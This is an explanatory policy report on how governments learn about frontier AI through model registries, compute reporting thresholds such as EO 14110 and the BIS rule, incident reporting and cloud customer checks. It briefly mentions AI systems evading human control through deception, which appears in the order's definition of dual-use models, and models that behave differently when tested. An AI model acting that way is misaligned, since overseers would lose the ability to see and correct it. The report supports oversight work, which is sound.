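# Government visibility into frontier AI: model registration, compute reporting and incident reporting, 2023–2026

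## What governments need to know about frontier AI, and three ways of finding out

Government visibility into frontier AI is what public authorities know about the most capable general-purpose AI models, including which companies are developing them, how large the next ones will be, what they can do and what has gone wrong with them. A small number of companies train these models and supply most of what governments know about them. In 2023 and 2024 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, joined other researchers in asking governments to register frontier systems, monitor large training runs and require developers to report incidents. China, the European Union and several US states now impose some requirement of this kind. The US federal government created one by executive order in 2023 and revoked it in 2025.

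### What outsiders can and cannot see

A developer trains a frontier model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months in a data centre that it owns or rents. An outsider can see the building and perhaps estimate its power supply, but only the developer knows how much of the cluster is training a given model, and on what data. The developer also runs most of the tests of the finished model and decides which results to publish.

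Once an AI system is released to customers, a regulator can learn about it without the developer's help. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the sources: the system's appearance on the market, user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. A system used only by the developer's employees provides none of these.

That matters because internal use is more than a short wait before launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, is based on the expectation that companies will use their most advanced systems in-house first. The in-house version can also differ from the public one. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which developers often use for research. They also describe internal systems that can read proprietary code or launch further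 training runs. A regulator who studies the public chatbot may therefore be studying a more restricted system than the one the company uses internally.

Legal powers to demand information aren't enough on their own, because a regulator has to know that a law covers a company before it can use the law against that company. Whether the law applies depends on facts the regulator lacks (how much compute, what capabilities, what use). Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of September 2025 under which the Department of Energy could ask developers for code, training data and model weights. A company could run a very capable model internally for years in breach of the bill, and the department would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model. Nuclear and drug regulators have more information to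 begin with. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial protocols and results before and during testing.

### Registration, compute reporting and incident reporting

Three instruments can bring facts to a government that does not yet know what to ask for.

Registration means entering a developer, model or service in an official record. A government learns from the register at least who is building AI. What else it learns, such as what they are building, depends on what the law requires developers to enter. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's register will identify developers but not the systems they run internally.

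Compute reporting means telling a government about large training runs, or about the computing clusters able to carry them out. It is the instrument for learning about models in advance, because a developer plans the size of a run before starting it. The report can therefore arrive before the model exists, and a report on a new cluster can arrive even earlier. The government learns the size of the run or cluster and perhaps a date, but not what the model will be able to do.

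Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that an event of a defined kind has happened. The government learns what has gone wrong, which may be the most useful thing it can learn, but it learns this only after the event. Kwon and Casper add that a regulator who sees only failures cannot compare them with normal operations.

Registration, compute reporting and incident reporting leave a large gap even when combined. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information that developers should provide about internally deployed models into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A register that only lists developers covers none of these. A compute report gives a hint about capabilities, and an incident report shows that a mitigation has failed. To see a developer's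 own test results, a government needs something more, such as regular risk summaries or the power to request documents.

### How to count training compute

Compute reporting needs a number that a developer can calculate and a law can name. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) that go into training a model. For a large language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every part of the network works on every piece of text, a simple approximation holds:

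C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that make up the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. A forward pass through the network produces a prediction, using about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust every parameter, using about four more.

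Meta published the figures needed to try this out. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, described a dense model with 405 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that much compute, but only 38% of the 10^26-operation threshold in US Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53. Most models are far below both thresholds. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculates that the Chinese model Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the EU figure.

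A developer can also count from the hardware side. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, and the hardware version is

C = N × L × H × U

with N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second and U the share of that peak which the chips achieve on average. In an example with Nvidia's H100 chip, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would occupy 10,000 chips for about 89 days. This is also why a government might ask about clusters as well as runs, since the size of a cluster limits what its owner can train in a given time.

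Both formulas are harder to apply than they look. Many models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. For these models, *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters, so an outsider who multiplied by the total would get too high a figure. The European Commission wants developers to include the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even for samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one. It tolerates an error of 30% in the estimate, which would not move Llama 3.1 405B across either legal threshold but could easily move a model close to one across it.

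The larger difficulty for a government is getting the values of P and D, or of N, L and U. Anyone can check the Llama figure because Meta published its inputs. When a developer doesn't publish these inputs, outsiders have to base their estimates on guesses. A reporting duty replaces those guesses with the developer's own number.

### Incidents, near misses and the design of a reporting system

"Incident" has no settled meaning in AI policy. This report uses the definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which counts any event that caused harm or could have caused it. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss.

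They place both in a sequence of four stages. A hazard is a property of a system that enables it to cause harm, such as a dangerous capability that testers find in a model. The hazard becomes a situation when the developer releases the model to the public, because the model is then in an environment where it could do damage. It is a near miss if a user has an AI system make a political deepfake but social media platforms remove it before it spreads. It is a harm event if an attacker uses a cyberweapon that an AI system wrote. People can notice incidents by their effects, but someone has to look for hazards and situations through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other tests. An incident can also happen without a public release, since a model can cause harm during training or testing.

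Near misses matter because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harm events. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI, but if they are, a system that collects only harm events will miss most of the available warnings.

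Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare, and identified seven dimensions that the designers of any reporting system have to decide on.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
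| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

Proposals for AI incident reporting have often left these choices open. Wei and Heim coded 30 articles on the subject against the framework. Three addressed all seven dimensions, and 18 did not discuss whether reporting should be mandatory.

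The choices also constrain one another, and the policy goal probably has the most influence on the others. People report their own mistakes more readily when they won't be fined, so a system built for learning tends to be voluntary and to protect the reporter. A system built for accountability needs mandatory reporting and a regulator who can act on the reports. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals.

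### Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which policy discussions often conflate. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments that depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice from a company to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and it is usually required by law.

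The brief argues that near misses mostly belong in the voluntary channel, because broad mandatory triggers would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and companies would share less if a shared finding could create a legal duty to report. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, but its concern about volume is fair, and Wei and Heim share it. They are less firm about the remedy. They say near-miss systems tend to be voluntary but could be mandatory, provided that nobody is punished for reporting an event that did no harm.

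How well voluntary reporting works seems to depend heavily on the industry. The most commonly cited model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes reporters' names. The rail industry copied the design, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of some 800 US railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim suspect that AI may be closer to rail, because competition discourages developers from sharing technical details. Companies do file reports when the law requires it. By one estimate Wei and Heim cite, 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database came from device manufacturers under a legal duty.

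A simpler problem with relying on the voluntary channel is that a government may not be part of it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 the Forum described a pilot among its member companies and was still exploring how to share with governments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) to run mandatory and voluntary reporting side by side and add a channel for the public, arguing that each misses incidents on its own.

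### Five questions for any reporting law

A law can contain one of the three instruments and still tell a government very little. Five questions bring out the difference.

1. Who must report? Silence from a company outside the duty looks the same as silence from a company with nothing to report.

2. What triggers the report? Companies read triggers closely. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, found that companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had taken the encryption key as well.

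3. What does the report contain? It may be a summary or the underlying data, and a first alert or a finished analysis. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. Wei and Heim suggest a way round this for severe incidents: a brief notice soon after discovery, which the company later amends with the results of its investigation.

4. Who receives it? A regulator can act on a report, though companies may be warier of telling a regulator. Regulators also have a motive not to look too hard for incidents that would reflect badly on them.

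5. Who can check it? Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, found no mechanism in the California or New York laws for verifying independently what developers submit about their internal systems. CSET would give part of the job to an independent agency that investigates the root causes of significant incidents, as investigative boards do for transport accidents.

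## What Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for in 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, about a week before the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other researchers published a short consensus paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. Their co-authors included Andrew Yao, China's first Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics. The paper warned that people could lose control of autonomous AI systems and that governments lacked the institutions to prevent misuse.

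In their one sentence on reporting, they asked regulators to require "model registration, whistleblower protections, incident reporting, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer usage". A few days later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which created some duties of this kind. In May 2024, the day before the second summit opened in Seoul, the group, by then 25 people, published a longer version of the paper in *Science*.

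### What changed between the versions

"Model registration" could mean anything from a form that a company submits on launch day to a record that it opens when training begins. In a revised preprint, Bengio and colleagues changed the phrase to "registration of frontier systems in development". This wording would cover fewer models, but the duty to register would start before release. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the *Science* article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), uses a third wording, which adds data sets and extends the duty over a system's whole life.

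| Subject | Preprint, October 2023 | *Science*, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | "model registration" | "key information on frontier AI systems and their data sets throughout their life cycle" |
| Incidents | "incident reporting" | Unchanged |
| Whistleblowers | "whistleblower protections" | Unchanged |
| Monitoring | "monitoring of model development and supercomputer usage" | Unchanged |
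| Access for testing | Regulators, before deployment | External auditors, on site, from the start of development |

The biggest change is in access for testing. In 2023, some of the authors suggested in a policy supplement to the preprint that evaluators could work without full access to a model, which would protect the developer's trade secrets. By 2024, the authors wanted auditors to have "white-box" access, meaning they could examine a model's internals, and to be able to fine-tune it (train it a little further to see what it could do).

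The change seems to be partly a response to what governments had done in the meantime. In *Science*, the authors criticized policies that only require companies to report "voluntary or underspecified model evaluations shortly before deployment", citing Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act. They also had little confidence in the evaluations themselves, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. The model may behave differently in a slightly different setting.

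The policy supplement also makes the reporting requests more specific. It asks for a registry of large systems "in training or deployment" and reports on every training run above some computational budget. It asks governments to monitor the use of both public and private supercomputers, check customers' identities and record the results in a central database. Labs would also report incidents, defined broadly as cases in which an AI system displayed harmful behaviour or a new dangerous capability. In Wei and Heim's sequence, a dangerous capability is a hazard, so a company would have to report it before anything had gone wrong.

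Whistleblower protection got less elaboration, although it may be the request that depends least on a company's cooperation.

### Why government insight came before other measures

Every version of the paper places government insight directly after the call for expert institutions and before safety standards, liability, licensing and the power to halt development. The paper gives the reason for this insight in only half a sentence ("to enable effective regulation" in the preprint, "to identify risks" in *Science*), but the rest of the argument explains the order fairly well.

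Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors expected larger models to develop capabilities that nobody had programmed or predicted, and that developers might discover only after deployment. If that is right, a regulator can't list the dangerous models in advance. In *Science* they therefore proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, with looser requirements if progress slows. Such a rule works only if someone outside the company knows that a model has reached the milestone. Similarly, a government can't use a power to halt a training run if it doesn't know about the run.

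The authors pointed to pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy to show that oversight of a dangerous technology can work. In *Science* they added aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies write "safety cases", structured arguments with evidence that a product's risks will stay within acceptable limits. These comparisons support oversight in general more than any particular reporting duty, since the authors didn't describe what a drug or nuclear regulator receives. They also acknowledged that AI differs from the other technologies in its potential to act autonomously, improve explosively and behave adversarially. Speed is probably the difference that matters most for reporting, because an annual report could easily describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

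### What the authors left open

A consensus paper of a few pages was never going to contain a draft statute, and most of the practical questions remained unanswered.

- Threshold: the authors wanted scrutiny of the few most powerful systems, "trained on billion-dollar supercomputers", but gave no figure in FLOP. The supplement's "particular computational budget" has no number either.
- Recipient: they wrote of "regulators" and national institutions without naming an agency.
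- Deadline: they gave none, for incidents or for training runs.
- Penalties: they wanted developers to be liable for foreseeable harm, and wanted enforceable consequences attached to risk assessments. They set no penalty for a company that failed to register or report.
- Confidentiality: they did not settle whether the public could read the register or the incident reports.

Other researchers were working on these details at the time, in some cases the same people.

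### A national registry with a ban on unregistered models

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-wrote both the preprint and the *Science* article, had published a more concrete plan three months before the preprint. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) started from the observation that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about generative AI.

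They would set the threshold by size (parameters or training compute) and capabilities, slightly above GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could keep the registry. Developers would have to confidentially describe their models' size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the models or the data files. A company that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would face substantial penalties, including at least removal from the registry.

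Removal would be a serious punishment because the plan would also make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Customers would then have a reason to ask for proof of registration, and a developer without it would struggle to sell anything. The government could rely partly on customers to enforce registration instead of searching for every offender itself.

That mechanism depends on customers, though, so it wouldn't work for a model that a company uses only in-house. *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, would have developers report their models "before public deployment", so a company could use a model internally for a long time without the government knowing. The Bengio group's wording, "in development", covers this period, but a regulator would need a way to enforce it that doesn't rely on customers.

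Hadfield and colleagues wanted registration to start without safety requirements attached. They contrasted this with the draft EU AI Act, which would have put details of foundation models in a public database and added substantive duties. They also expected responsible developers to comply and those that refused to attract the attention of law enforcement. This seems optimistic if the registry is the government's only source of information, because the government would not know about a company that never registered.

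### Customer checks by compute providers

A developer that avoids a registry still needs computing power, and most AI developers rent it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) proposed that the US government get information from the companies that rent out computing power. Know-Your-Customer rules already require banks to verify who their clients are. US cloud providers had no such obligation when they rented out advanced AI chips, and a Chinese company could rent by the hour the chips that export controls prevented it from buying.

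A cloud provider bills by the chip-hour, so it already has the figures needed to calculate a customer's compute by the hardware method. If a customer crossed a threshold, the provider would verify the customer's identity and keep records. If the customer matched the government's "high-risk" profile, the provider would report the customer to the government, which could order the provider to refuse access. The Department of Commerce would build the capacity to run the scheme and work with industry to revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

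Egan and Heim took their definition of a frontier model from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which the Bengio group also cited in support of registration and monitoring. The paper defines frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit dangerous capabilities". A cloud provider can't apply that test to a model its customer hasn't finished training, but it can count the operations used to train it, so in practice the definition becomes a compute threshold.

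Provider records are useful to a government because they come from someone other than the developer. The government could use them to check a developer's own figures, and Egan and Heim suggested using the scheme to see whether leading companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. Cloud access is also easier to control than hardware, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after export.

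A customer could get round the scheme by splitting a training run among several cloud providers, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. A harder problem is that the scheme would miss technology companies that train models in their own data centres. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for these companies to keep the same records on their internal use, but left this for further research. Since some of the largest developers train models this way, a scheme limited to cloud customers would fall well short of the "monitoring of supercomputer usage" in the preprint.

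Others wanted to go further. In July 2023 CNAS (2023), a Washington security policy think tank, recommended tracking data centres that could efficiently produce frontier models, alongside customer checks. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that compute providers should have their own legal obligations, to help governments verify whether developers comply with AI rules.

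### Responsible reporting and who gets to see what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, April 2024) gave the most detailed proposal for what reports should contain. It is the only work the Bengio group cited for its list of reporting requests in *Science*. Hadfield and Heim were among its ten authors, and three of the ten did the work at Google DeepMind, so some of the proposal came from inside a company that would have to report.

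Kolt and colleagues proposed sending different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, including the architecture, compute, data and training objectives of current and upcoming training runs. In the cybersecurity version, developers would also list the cloud providers and the physical locations of the data centres. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, other developers and independent experts, because all of them could use it to prevent similar incidents.

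They counted death, serious injury, damage to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity breaches as incidents, and explicitly included near misses. They noted that the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from deployed systems. Developers would also report evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find new software vulnerabilities or help with biological weapons.

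To persuade companies to take part, Kolt and colleagues proposed a principle of reciprocity, under which only developers that contributed information would receive any from the others. Under a voluntary scheme, companies could also pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages if they participated in good faith. If reporting became mandatory, they favoured sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting and approved auditors to help detect it.

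Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors did not settle when reports would be due. The deadline could be a fixed number of days before deployment, or the point when a model crosses a capability threshold. A deadline tied to deployment is easier to enforce, but it misses internal models, as does a registry that starts at release.

### Trade secrets, small developers and reports nobody can interpret

Companies had good commercial reasons to resist these measures, and the proposals addressed several of those reasons. The most obvious was that a report on a training run would be valuable to a competitor. Hadfield and colleagues answered that disclosures would be confidential and that the model would stay with its developer. Kolt and colleagues proposed keeping technical details out of any document that other companies could read, so an incident report would describe the hazardous use but omit the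 model's architecture and training data. They would also remove the reporting company's name where possible, though they admitted that readers might guess it.

These answers address the risk of disclosure to competitors reasonably well. They address theft less well, because a government database of frontier training methods would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. The authors responded by demanding high security from the recipients. The request in *Science* for on-site white-box access makes the trade-secret problem harder, and the 2023 supplement's suggestion that evaluators could do without full access no longer resolves it.

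A related worry is that a developer might run fewer safety tests if it had to disclose results that could later be used against it in court. Kolt and colleagues proposed safe harbours to protect companies from liability arising from their participation. But the Bengio group wanted developers to be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee, and a safety report is good evidence of what a company foresaw. A legislator who wanted both would have to decide how far the safe harbour extended.

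The authors mostly agreed with the critics about the burden on small developers. Bengio and colleagues wanted institutions to avoid "undue bureaucratic hurdles for small, predictable AI models", and the other proposals used thresholds for the same purpose. In *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a University of Oxford press release for the *Science* article, Russell called the general complaint that regulation stifles innovation ridiculous and said that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. That is a fair point about the largest developers, but it doesn't address the burden on a small developer that crosses a threshold.

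A fixed threshold will also catch smaller companies over time. The *Science* article gives an estimate that AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the same amount of compute would cost just over a third as much after three years. This is a reason to revise the threshold regularly, as Egan and Heim proposed.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments might not understand the reports. Kolt and colleagues listed this among the main obstacles and wrote that governments would have to develop a new "muscle", which would take significant time and talent. Hadfield and colleagues were more hopeful, because they expected civil servants to gain expertise by running the registry. The Bengio group doubted that governments could gain the necessary skills quickly, and wanted developers to have to prove that their systems were safe; someone in government would still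 have to judge the proof. The Oxford press release gives the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget as $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the FDA.

### The requests

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors made six requests about what governments should be able to find out, apart from their proposals on liability, licensing and safety standards. The list draws on the *Science* article and the more specific wording of the 2023 policy supplement.

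1. A register of frontier AI systems, including those still in training, with key information on each system and its data sets throughout its life cycle.
2. Reports from developers on training runs above a set amount of compute.
3. Monitoring of supercomputer use in government and industry, with customer identity checks and a central database of the results.
4. Reports from developers on incidents in which an AI system displayed harmful behaviour or a new dangerous capability.
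5. Legal protection for whistleblowers at the major AI companies.
6. Access to frontier systems for external auditors from the start of development, deep enough to test for dangerous capabilities.

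## US Executive Order 14110: reporting of large training runs and computing clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, partly met two of the six requests, those for reports on large training runs and for monitoring of supercomputers. The reporting duties are in section 4.2 of the order, whose text appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing very large models and from anyone who owned a very large computing cluster. It contained no duty to report incidents and no protection for whistleblowers.

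### What companies had to report

An executive order instructs federal agencies, not companies, so Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies such as OpenAI and Google to report. The department needed a statute that let it do so, and Biden chose the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industry and national defence.

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer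 had added safeguards against such uses.

These companies had to keep the government informed about three things:

- Training: any current or planned work to train such a model, and the physical and digital security around it.
- Weights: who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft.
- Tests: the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

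The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run relating to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Section 4.2 required a company to report the results of "any" such tests, but didn't require it to run them. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon therefore had no result to report. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors criticised this weakness in *Science*. They also complained that reports would come too late, which seems less fair, because a company had to report a training run while still planning it. Section 4.2 also applied whether or not the company ever released the model, so on paper it covered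 the internal systems that a registry tied to public release would miss.

The duty to report clusters was simpler and applied to more kinds of owner. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cloud provider that rented out chips but trained no models would have had to report too.

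### The thresholds for models and clusters

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on capabilities, which nobody can test before training, so Biden asked the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Interim thresholds applied in the meantime:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
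- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- a cluster in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The order counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, presumably so that a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by changing the number format.

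The cluster threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in ordinary "dense" calculations, so

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips deliver

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

and they would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The smallest reportable cluster could therefore train the smallest reportable model in about a month. The same run would take about 58 days on a smaller cluster of 50,000 chips, and about 116 days on 25,000. A company could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report, and the government would depend on the company to declare the run.

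The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. On the same assumptions, 100 H100s would reach it in 29 days. Many university groups and small companies could rent that many GPUs, so this threshold could have applied to many developers beyond the handful of large AI companies.

The cluster threshold uses theoretical speed, which is practical because an owner can work it out from the number and type of chips without knowing what customers will do with them. But the order left some doubt about which theoretical speed to use. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the US law firm Morrison Foerster, cites an Nvidia datasheet that gives 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100, twice the 989 trillion in the European Commission's example. The higher figure is the speed with sparsity, a feature that lets Nvidia's chips run about twice as fast when half the numbers in a calculation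 are zeros in a fixed pattern. Developers rarely train large models this way. On the higher figure, though, the threshold falls to about 50,500 chips, so two owners of identical clusters could have disagreed about whether they had to report.

### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys the defence industry, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The responses were the first compelled reports under the order.

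Most of what is known about the survey comes from a few sentences in a proposed rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) that September. BIS confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, but it did not name the companies, say how many there were or describe their answers. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples of companies that would have to disclose their work. They are likely recipients, but the article came out more than two months before the survey.

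BIS also proposed that companies that had already answered its survey would report only changes since then. This suggests that it had not run a second survey in the eight months before the proposal, even though Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis".

### The proposed quarterly rule

The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have turned the survey into a standing duty. It worked as follows.

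1. On 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company would email BIS a notice of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification, with the option of asking for more time.
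4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. After that it could stop until it again had something to report.

The confirmations are a sensible way to deal with gaps in reporting. They would have let BIS know that a company that had reported once but had no more large runs was still aware of the duty. They wouldn't have helped with a company that had never reported.

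In its first notice, a company would have disclosed little more than the existence of a plan. BIS would have got most of the information it wanted from the company's answers to its questions, which would have covered the same subjects as the order: training, weights and red-team tests. BIS added a fourth subject, which covered other information about safety and reliability and any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". It attributed this subject to section 4.2, though the order lists only the other three. The addition would have allowed BIS to ask about incidents, but a company would have had to report them only if BIS asked.

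The six-month look-ahead would have given BIS good warning of runs planned well in advance, but less warning of runs decided on late. Suppose a company filed its notice on 15 April, decided a week later to start a new run, and began on 1 May with 100,000 H100s. The run would pass 10^26 operations around 30 May. The next notice would be due on 15 July, and BIS might not receive detailed answers until the second half of August. Frontier developers probably plan their largest runs further ahead than this, since they have to reserve the chips, but the quarterly reporting interval is still about three times the 29 days this run would take to pass the threshold.

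BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but made several changes to how companies would count.

| Trigger | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General model | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological-sequence model | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
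| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

The words "without sparsity" make clear that a cluster would need 100,000 H100 chips to reach the threshold. BIS also specified that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations, so a developer cannot halve its total by counting the pair as one. BIS closed a more serious gap by dropping the single-data-centre condition, because a company could otherwise have split a cluster between two neighbouring buildings, connected the halves and reported neither. The faster network requirement, however, would have excluded some clusters that the order covered, probably mostly data centres not designed for training large models.

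The change from "model" to "training run" could have affected which models developers had to report. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and later spends another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 1.2 × 10^26, is over the order's threshold. Under the BIS wording, the developer could argue that these were two separate runs, each below the threshold. BIS defined training to include both pre-training and fine-tuning, but its definition does not make clear whether a developer has to add them together.

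BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. The total burden would be about 5,000 hours a year. For each of 15 companies, that is about 333 hours, or roughly two months' work for one employee, which would probably not have slowed down a company able to buy 100,000 chips. Because so few companies exceeded the thresholds, BIS was mostly setting up a system for future models, and it expected to revise the thresholds as the technology advanced.

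The duty would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States, but not a Chinese company training a model in China.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, thought the proposed rule was too narrow. In its comment to BIS, the institute recommended broader quarterly reports to give a more valid picture of red-team results and safety practices (Chaudhry, 2024). It also asked for a confidential channel through which workers at AI companies could report to the government, and for a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. Either would have given BIS a source other than the developer's own account. The rule's written questions provided no such source, although the Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records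 and premises and take sworn testimony.

### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a separate proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, to collect information from companies that rent out computing power. Egan and Heim had recommended collecting such information a few weeks before Biden signed the order. The proposal would have required these companies to check the identities of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. The identity checks came mainly from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, on malicious cyber activity, and the reporting requirement came from Executive Order 14110.

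Each US cloud provider would have to check identities through a "Customer Identification Program". The provider would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also have to verify the identity of foreign customers, using methods of its choice that gave it a reasonable belief about who they were. It would do the same for anyone who exercised substantial control over a corporate customer or owned at least 25% of it. BIS left out national identity numbers because it considered them unnecessary and too burdensome to verify.

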